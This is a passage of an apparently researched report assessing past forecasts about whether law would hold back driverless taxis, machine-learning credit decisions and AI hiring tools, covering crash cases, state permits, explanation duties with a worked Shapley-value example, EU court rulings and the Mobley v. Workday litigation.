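On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road. According to Marchant and Bazzi, the car's laser sensor had reportedly detected her six seconds earlier, enough time to stop. But Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the operator in the driver's seat was watching a television show on her phone. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

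The case fits Marchant and Bazzi's argument that courts may hold automated cars to a higher standard. They thought a human driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, so the claim against Uber depended on what its car could detect. Another of their examples, which fits even better, is a December 2017 crash in San Francisco in which a motorcyclist collided with a GM car that was driving itself. Police reported that only the motorcyclist was at fault, but he sued and GM settled. Neither case reached a jury, so they didn't show how jurors would weigh a car's overall safety.

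GM's driverless taxi company, Cruise, had more trouble with regulators than with juries. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Within about three weeks, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension stopped the driverless cars in California at once. GM stopped funding the taxi business more than a year later, in December 2024, partly for commercial reasons. It cited the time and money the business would need and the growing competition.

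The largest award came in a case about driver assistance. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, a level 2 system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had bent down to look for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

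*Benavides* supports part of the pessimists' argument. Although Tesla could blame a distracted driver, the jury imposed punitive damages of the size that Marchant and Bazzi had feared. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had oversold what it could do, so the case was not about a safe driverless car that met an unforeseeable situation. The verdict also did not stop Tesla from selling driver assistance or running its taxi service in Austin.

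Regulation also acted faster than liability in these cases. The DMV took action against Cruise within weeks, without waiting for anyone to sue. The Benavides family waited six years for a verdict, and Tesla kept selling its cars during that time.

### States that withheld permission

US law leaves much of the decision about driverless cars to the states. MASSterList, a Massachusetts political newsletter, describes a patchwork of rules in 25 states and no coherent federal policy. The federal government can still delay an unusual vehicle. Zoox's purpose-built taxi needed an exemption from federal safety standards before it could carry paying passengers. NHTSA granted one on 30 July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

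In California, a driverless car company first needs a DMV permit to operate, and the CPUC then decides whether it may carry passengers. Cruise received the CPUC's first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and its first full driverless permit a year later. Waymo needs further approval when it expands. In a letter of 14 August 2026, the CPUC (2026) ruled on Waymo's request to serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The approval covers 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

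New York has not let companies run driverless services. Waymo received a permit in August 2025 to test in New York City with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run pilot services outside the city with no one in the driver's seat. She withdrew the plan a month later. Her spokesperson said that "the support was not there", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Waymo's eight-car test in the city expired on 31 March, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026).

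The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and rideshare drivers, had opposed the plan because some drivers could lose their jobs, and it celebrated the plan's withdrawal, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributes the plan's failure to pressure from lawmakers and labour groups. In September a Waymo-backed group began a new campaign with several well-known former officials, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

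In Massachusetts a 2016 executive order allows testing, but no law provides for a driverless taxi service. Governor Maura Healey's office planned to include such a law in an economic development bill in 2026, but dropped the plan after meeting labour leaders from groups including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Wilkins (2026) summarises the *Boston Globe*'s account of the meeting in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. A separate bill, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*, would require a human operator in every automated vehicle that carries passengers or goods. In October, drivers' unions and other groups warned a legislative committee about jobs and safety, according to Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*.

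The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, helped defeat autonomous vehicle bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* that Waymo's cars were mapping Chicago in November while an Illinois bill for an autonomous vehicle pilot programme had stalled.

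If the law had allowed it, Waymo would probably have started at least a small passenger service in New York or Massachusetts by now. It was already operating in ten other cities and lobbying hard for permission, and Hochul's plan would have let companies apply in 2026. Snow is one reason for doubt, because Waymo's long-running services are in warm cities and its cars on Boston's winter streets had human drivers.

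Templeton predicted this fight in a comment below his 2012 post, writing that taxi drivers would be upset and that the owners of taxi licences would "fight tooth and nail anything that breaks their monopoly". Marchant and Lindor's article covered courts, juries and possible legal protections for makers, but not opposition from drivers.

Britain has instead assigned liability by statute. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. An injured person therefore doesn't have to prove a software defect before getting paid, which removes much of the uncertainty behind Marchant and Lindor's argument. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national system of prior permission. The government can refuse permission, and a company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised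 car drives.

### The verdict for each kind of barrier

Marchant and Lindor's warning remains largely untested. It depended on two conditions, that juries ignore overall safety and that the cars fail at a significant rate. Waymo's cars did not meet the second condition between 2021 and 2024, and testing the first will take more jury trials involving cars with no driver. Marchant and Bazzi's claim that liability was among the greatest obstacles in 2020 looks doubtful, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public that year and kept expanding. Villasenor was right, at least for taxis, that courts could handle the cases without new laws to protect makers. Templeton's predictions were the most accurate. He expected the price to include crash costs, named punitive damages as the real danger, and foresaw the taxi trade's opposition.

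| Barrier | Verdict to December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact liability, driverless taxis | No visible effect | Waymo expanded under ordinary liability law, with few claims |
| After-the-fact liability, private driverless cars | No visible effect | None above level 3 on sale, but the technology may explain that |
| Insurance | No visible effect | Waymo meets California's insurance rules |
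| Prior permission in California | Delayed | The DMV halted Cruise's working service; Waymo kept growing |
| Prior permission in New York and Massachusetts | Blocked | No driverless taxi service, though Waymo sought permission |

Step 6 of the scoring method matters most for New York and Massachusetts. A forecaster who said in 2012 that the law would keep driverless taxis out of Boston until 2026 got the outcome right. If the forecaster's reason was that nobody could be held accountable for a crash, the reasoning gets no credit, because the pressure on both governors came mainly from people who drive for a living.

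## Lending: the prediction that duties to explain would rule out opaque models

American lenders need no permit to change their credit models, unlike driverless taxi companies, which New York kept off its streets by withholding permission. Forecasters instead expected the duty to explain refusals to hold back lenders' use of learning systems. They reasoned that a lender can't lawfully let a model refuse people if it can't say why the model refused them.

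By then, lenders had been using software to refuse loans for decades. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, built its first credit scoring system in 1958, and such systems were standard in US consumer lending by the 1990s. A scorecard gives points for each factor, such as years in the same job, and adds them up. Statisticians choose the points by fitting them to records of past loans, so a scorecard also learns from data in a loose sense. However, a clerk can check the result by hand.

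The predictions were about models that don't simply add up fixed points for each fact about an applicant. In a neural network, or in a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, a late payment may lower one applicant's score by 10 points and another's by 90, depending on the rest of the application. In this section, "machine learning" means models of this kind. Automated refusals by simpler models are not evidence against the predictions, because that technology is older than the predictions.

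### Forecasts of a ban

Two years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) described its Article 22 as "potentially prohibiting a wide swath of algorithms" then in use. Their examples included credit and insurance risk assessments. They thought any adequate explanation would have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and saw little hope of explaining the weights in a neural network with many layers.

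The word "potentially" makes this a warning rather than an unqualified forecast. Goodman and Flaxman also called the difficulties the law created "good problems to have" and pointed to promising research on measuring how much each input influences a model's output without looking inside the model.

In January 2018 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tweeted without qualification that from 25 May the EU would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". (Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.) He gave a date, a technology and an outcome, so the prediction is easy to check. In May the law professor Lilian Edwards told Fortune (2018) that nobody can see how machine-learning systems reach a decision, because they are not rule-based software.

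In the United States, people in the credit industry often drew a similar conclusion from the rule that lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. They seldom said when they expected it to happen, so their prediction is harder to check.

Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018), an article on the reaction to the tweet, concluded that the GDPR would not outlaw deep learning. It quoted Thomas Dinsmore of the software company Cloudera, who argued that a duty to explain affects the system that makes the decision but "need not influence the choice of methods" for training models. The article also noted that many uses, such as machine translation, need no explanation.

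### What the two laws forbid

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Even then the lender may go ahead under the exceptions for contracts, consent and authorising laws. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also require the lender to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

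The GDPR prohibits some fully automated decisions and requires companies to disclose certain information about those it permits, but it doesn't prohibit any type of model. A bank may use a neural network if an exception applies and the bank can give the required information, or if an employee makes the decision with the help of the network's output.

American lenders must send a notice of refusal, called an adverse action notice, whether or not a person took part in the decision. The official interpretation of Regulation B gives a method for identifying the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just passed. This is simple for a scorecard, but a neural network has no fixed points for each factor, which made the American prediction plausible.

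### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR required anyone to explain an individual decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that it did not. In KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (March 2018), Wachter said the "right to explanation" comes only from a line in Recital 71, and recitals can't create rights on their own. The European Parliament had recommended making the right binding, but the final text did not do so. On this reading, a refused applicant could learn how the scoring system worked in general but not why it had refused her. Wachter added that court rulings could still create such a right.

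Selbst and Powles's 2017 article *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* argued instead that the right follows from Articles 13 to 15, whatever one calls it. On their reading, the information has to be meaningful to the applicant, who probably has no technical training. It should also let her use her other rights, for example by telling her enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

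They nevertheless opposed a fixed formula for explanations. They wrote that requiring every explanation to list the principal factors might exclude neural networks that a firm could usefully explain in some other way. They accepted that if the law required something a technology couldn't provide, firms would have to stop using that technology.

Wachter and her colleagues had also suggested that even trivial human involvement could take a decision outside Article 22, since it would not rest "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in draft guidelines of October 2017 and wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

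Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, thought both camps were paying too much attention to the GDPR's wording. The EU's 1995 directive had similar language on automated decisions but weak enforcement, while the GDPR gave regulators much greater powers. Casey therefore expected the regulators' interpretation to matter most, and predicted that regular audits of algorithms would become the norm for companies.

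### How lenders get reasons out of a complex model

One solution is to restrict the model before training it, for example by requiring that more late payments never raise a score, or by limiting how many inputs may interact. This may reduce accuracy, but it makes the model's behaviour easier to describe. In 2018 Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, announced a neural network for credit scoring that it had constrained in this way so that the model could produce reasons for a refusal.

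Another solution is to leave the model unchanged and divide its score among the inputs afterwards. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among its members. In credit, the method divides the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the inputs.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 650. It compares each refused applicant with a typical borrower who scored exactly 650. One refused applicant has more debt, more late payments and a shorter credit history than that borrower, and she scores 510. The lender has to divide the 140-point difference among those three inputs. To do so, it runs the model on every combination of her figures and the typical borrower's.

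| Figures taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 650 |
| Debt | 620 |
| Late payments | 610 |
| Credit history | 640 |
| Debt and late payments | 560 |
| Debt and credit history | 570 |
| Late payments and credit history | 600 |
| All three | 510 |

Adding the debt alone lowers the score by 30 points, but adding it after the late payments and the short history lowers the score by 90, from 600 to 510. Because the loss depends on the order in which the lender replaces the figures, Shapley's method averages the loss over all possible orders.

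| Order of replacement | Debt | Late payments | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payments, history | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Debt, history, late payments | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Late payments, debt, history | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Late payments, history, debt | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| History, debt, late payments | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| History, late payments, debt | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 50 | 30 |

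The three values add up to exactly 140. In general, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S) − v(S with i) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's figures. For debt, this gives 30/3 + 50/6 + 70/6 + 90/3 = 60. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so software takes a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

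The lender then prints the inputs with the largest values. In the wording of Regulation B's sample form, the notice would read:

1. Excessive obligations in relation to income
2. Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
3. Limited credit experience

If the lender had used a scorecard, each input would take the same number of points off the applicant's score regardless of the order in which the inputs were considered, and the Shapley values would equal the differences in points that the official method uses. The interpretation accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, so a lender can present Shapley values as an extension of the official method to models that don't assign fixed points to each input.

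### What the printed reasons leave out

If the applicant took the notice as advice and reduced her debt to the typical borrower's level, her score would rise only to 600, and the lender would refuse her again. In this example, she has to match the typical borrower on all three inputs to pass. The notice also omits the fact that her debt lowers her score three times as much in combination with her other figures as it does alone.

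The reasons also depend on the comparison. Regulation B's interpretation allows a lender to compare her with the average of all applicants instead. If those applicants had histories as short as hers but otherwise matched the typical borrower, the comparison score would be 640. Debt would then account for 80 of the missing points, late payments for 50 and history for none. The notice would no longer list "limited credit experience", even though the model and the applicant were the same.

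She also can't tell from the notice whether the model is fair, because it gives no figures for other applicants, which she would need for a claim of disparate impact. Goodman and Flaxman simulated a related problem in samples of 500 people, all with a 95 percent chance of repaying. Their imaginary lender approved people only if the lower end of the model's confidence interval was above 90 percent. When non-white people made up less than 30 percent of the sample, the model's estimates for them were so uncertain that the lender refused them all. The cause of such a refusal is a shortage of data about people like the applicant, which a list of reasons would not show.

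The explanation method may also describe the model badly. Calculating Shapley values can mean running the model on combinations of traits that hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history, where its output may mean little. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools from seven companies alongside free ones, and published the updated results in 2023. Some tools reliably identified important features of a model's behaviour, but no tool was best for every model and purpose, so a lender has to check its explanation method as well as its model.

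### How much lenders use machine learning

FinRegLab reported in 2021 that some US banks and other lenders were using machine learning to decide on credit, and that its use was furthest advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans. The duty to give reasons had taken effect in the 1970s, so it had not kept such models out of lending.

The clearest figures come from Upstart, whose models assess personal loan applications for banks and credit unions. When it went public in December 2020, about 70 percent of the loans it arranged were fully automated. In February 2026 the company said the share was more than 90 percent and that more than 100 lenders used its models.

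That percentage covers only loans that lenders made, so it doesn't show how many refused applications a person reviewed. The company's wording, "no human intervention by Upstart", also leaves open whether staff at the lending bank intervened. The percentage is still strong evidence against the prediction that the duty to explain would keep machine learning from deciding on loans without a person.

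Lenders have a commercial reason to take on the work of explaining their models' decisions. Upstart calculated in its *2025 Access to Credit Report* that its model approved 41 percent more applicants than a traditional model with seven inputs, at annual interest rates 33 percent lower. The company designed the comparison and built the traditional model itself, so the true advantage may be smaller. But a lender that believed half of those figures would spend a lot on explanation software before giving up the model.

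The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 firms across Britain's financial sector in 2024, and 75 percent were already using AI. Firms said 55 percent of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Of the firms using AI, 81 percent had some method of explaining it, and Shapley-based methods were among the most popular. These figures include fraud checks and office tasks, so they don't measure the share of British loans that a machine decides, but they suggest that firms commonly responded to opaque models by adding explanation tools.

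### American regulators after 2017

In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart its first no-action letter. Agency staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Upstart agreed to supply data about its lending. The CFPB renewed the arrangement in 2020 and ended it in June 2022 at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its model without waiting for the agency's review.

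This is close to the before-and-after comparison in step 6 of the scoring method. Upstart began lending in 2014, three years before it received the letter, and it automated a larger share of its loans in 2026 than when it gave the letter up. The company evidently did not need special protection to automate loans, although the letter may have reassured partner banks in the early years.

The CFPB was stricter in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. Its main point, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, is that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In a footnote, the agency warned that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which might be impossible for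 some models. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick reasons from the sample form that didn't reflect their real ones.

This was the American prediction stated as a legal rule, because a lender that could not give accurate reasons for its decisions could not use the model. But the agency did not say that complex models in general prevented lenders from giving accurate reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, though not necessarily permanently, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The duty in Regulation B remains, but federal examiners are now less likely to question how a lender chose its reasons, so more lenders may use looser models with weaker explanations.

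### European courts and the credit score

European courts have made the duty to explain stricter. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplies scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

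SCHUFA said that it made no decision and so owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it had not calculated it. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap in *C-634/21*, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. An agency whose scores play that role therefore needs one of Article 22's exceptions. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU sent the case back for the German court to decide whether national law provides one.

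The ruling gives lenders a reason to rely on more than the score, because a score that is one factor among several may not be "determining". The German consumer federation vzbv points out that there is no general definition of how much influence makes a score determining. Germany's parliament held a first reading of a new scoring law in May 2024, but the governing coalition broke up that November, before the bill had passed.

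The CJEU addressed what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was good, although the phone company had refused her for bad credit.

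An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of other scores from the months before and after hers. The CJEU put less emphasis on the mathematics and found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. A complicated formula doesn't satisfy that right, because most people can't understand it, and a firm can't refuse to explain its system because it is complex. If the firm claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

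The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed much the same thing with the computer scientist Chris Russell. In one of their examples, an applicant learns that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. A firm can work this out by running the model with different figures, even if the model's internal workings are opaque. The applicant in the worked example would learn that having less debt would not have been enough on its own, which the American notice leaves out.

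Selbst and Powles correctly argued that a right to explanation exists and could be flexible enough to allow neural networks. The courts did not adopt Wachter's reading, though she had allowed that they might develop the right later. Both cases were slow. OQ waited more than five years for a ruling, and CK won a final Austrian judgment in 2019 but had to go back to court to enforce it.

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. It awards points on twelve criteria, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026), and *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler 2026) reports that people can calculate their own result. This resembles an old-fashioned scorecard. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, SCHUFA says that about 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, and it expects about half of its customers to be using the new score by the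 end of 2026. The timing alone can't establish that the change was a direct result of the 2023 ruling, since SCHUFA had also faced public criticism of its secrecy for years.

### Rules that have not yet applied

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their makers will have to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. It was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). ComplexDiscovery lists credit scoring among the uses for which the duties now start on 2 December 2027.

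A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, including Article 22, to make it easier for firms to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. It was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Britain had already loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### The verdict on lending

Domingos was wrong, since deep learning remained legal in the EU after 25 May 2018. Article 22 did not apply to most of its uses, because they involve no significant decision about a person. Goodman and Flaxman's warning did not come true either, but their error was smaller because they wrote "potentially". They recommended research on input influence, which belongs to the same family of methods as the Shapley values lenders now use.

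The American prediction was based on a rule that had real force, but it wrongly assumed that lenders could not get legally acceptable reasons from a model too complex to read. Dinsmore saw that a firm can add the explanation when it makes a decision. He underestimated how much the duty to explain would affect training, at least in the United States, where some firms constrained their models to get usable reasons.

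| Barrier | Verdict to December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to give specific reasons | Reshaped | Firms constrained models or added tools that produce reasons; more than 90 percent of Upstart's loans are fully automated |
| GDPR limits on automated decisions and duty to explain | No visible effect | The courts strengthened the duty but left complex models legal; nothing yet ties SCHUFA's simpler score to the rulings |
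| EU AI Act duties for credit scoring | Not yet tested | They apply from 2 December 2027 |

The conclusion about the US needs some caution, because the duty to explain was not the only reason lenders held back from opaque models. US bank supervisors have expected banks to test and document their models since 2011, and a bank may prefer a simpler model because it is easier to fix when the economy changes. But neither reason would lead a lender to calculate a ranked list of factors for each applicant it refuses.

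## Hiring: whether discrimination law kept screening software out

An American employer can reject a job applicant without giving a reason, whereas a lender has to explain a refusal. Employers also don't need a permit to use screening software. Forecasters therefore saw discrimination law as the likely barrier, especially disparate-impact claims, which require no proof of intent to discriminate.

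### Two opposite forecasts

In the mid-2010s, some employment lawyers warned that picking applicants by statistical correlation was in tension with federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Software might reject one group far more often than another without the employer noticing, and plaintiffs could find the figures they needed to sue in the software's records. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a 2019 law review article, argued that algorithmic selection fitted poorly into the legal framework built around Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and other traits.

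These warnings were closer to advice than to forecasts. They implied that fear of disparate-impact lawsuits would deter employers from using screening software, but gave no date by which this would happen. A scorer can check that prediction only loosely.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, expected the law to have far less effect. They argued that software trained on past decisions can inherit the prejudices of the people who made them, usually without anyone intending it, and that this lack of intent rules out most claims of deliberate discrimination. Disparate-impact claims looked more promising, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. They also thought the source of the bias would be "unusually hard" to identify or to explain to a court. They made their argument in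 a written statement to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws.

### The legal test, with numbers

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the applicant first shows that a specific practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

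For the first step, lawyers often start with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines that compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Black | 400 | 72 | 18% |

The ratio of the two rates is 18/25, or 0.72. Because this is below 0.8, it suggests a disparate impact that deserves investigation. If the software had advanced eight more Black applicants, their rate would have been 20 percent and the ratio exactly 0.8.

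The rule is easier to satisfy when software rejects few people. If a program rejects 10 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, 90 and 80 percent pass. The ratio of those pass rates is 0.89, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold, even though Black applicants are twice as likely to be rejected.

Courts also ask whether chance could explain a gap in selection rates. The more applicants there are, the less likely chance is to produce a given gap, which helps plaintiffs. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 25 and 24 percent give a ratio of 0.96, but chance would almost never produce even that small difference. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* concluded that significance tests had little practical value for big data and proposed more flexible tests of reasonableness.

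Suppose the company trained its software on managers' ratings of past employees, and the managers had underrated Black staff. The software might reject Black applicants because it predicted those ratings accurately, and the company could then cite that accuracy as its business justification. So the lawyers' warning depended mainly on the first step, where software makes a gap easier to count, while Barocas and Selbst expected employers to win at the second.

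### How many employers use the software

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, found no reliable source for the share of employers using automated hiring tools. Later figures are not much more reliable. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a report by the résumé company MyPerfectResume in which 73 percent of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected up to 50 percent of applications before any human review. Sellers gives no sample size, and "up to 50 percent" could mean a very small share. He also cites a Reuters report that more than 80 percent of US employers use some form of AI screening, which includes much milder uses than automatic rejection.

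A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, has produced a more concrete count. The job seekers who gave statements for the plaintiffs had applied to about 600 employers through Workday's platform. By Workday's own count, 112 of those employers, less than a fifth, had switched on at least one of the three AI features at issue in the case. The employers are not a random sample, and some may have used another supplier's tools. Still, the count suggests that employers often buy a platform with AI features without using them.

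Most of the tools appear to rank or grade applicants rather than reject them. *Null Compliance* found no supplier in 2024 that seemed to offer fully automated hiring. Some automatic rejections come from simple screening questions, such as whether the applicant has a required licence, and involve no learning system. But ranking can also lead to rejections that nobody considers. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 50 top-ranked applications, the other 450 people miss out without anyone reading theirs.

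### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. The qualifications for one job matched those for the contract work he was already doing at the same company. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

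Workday's first defence was that a software supplier is not an employer. But the federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. The EEOC had supported this theory in a brief, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Workday's advertising helped Mobley's case, because its website promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

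Lin wrote that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the program to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, because the program would only be applying the employer's criterion. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly took part in choosing applicants. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had offered no facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers.

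In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which people must opt in to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied for jobs through Workday from 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. It includes these applicants only if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

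The standard for this step is low. Lin needed only plausible allegations of a common policy, and the order's only effect was to have other applicants notified of the case and let them join. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. (That number includes rejections by human recruiters, so it doesn't measure what the AI did.) Lin replied that being accused of widespread discrimination doesn't excuse a company from sending notices.

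*Mobley v. Workday* then slowed down. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) cancelled the deadline for the plaintiffs' class-action motion, and Judge Lin criticised their lawyers for "troubling delays" in gathering evidence. A March ruling on the latest complaint changed little, despite more dramatic accounts, as Bussing explained in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

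A more important ruling came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that its customers broke the law. Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalised signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday denied wrongdoing and said its technology considers only job qualifications.

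The age claim is legally vulnerable because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin disagrees, and her court is not bound by their rulings. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to the appeals court immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so an appeals court could still overturn a trial victory for the plaintiffs. Age claims are also easier to defend against than Title VII claims, because a defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

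By September the plaintiffs had asked Lin to certify a class action, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes. In one, Workday opposes classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, saying they would "sweep in millions of applicants". In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

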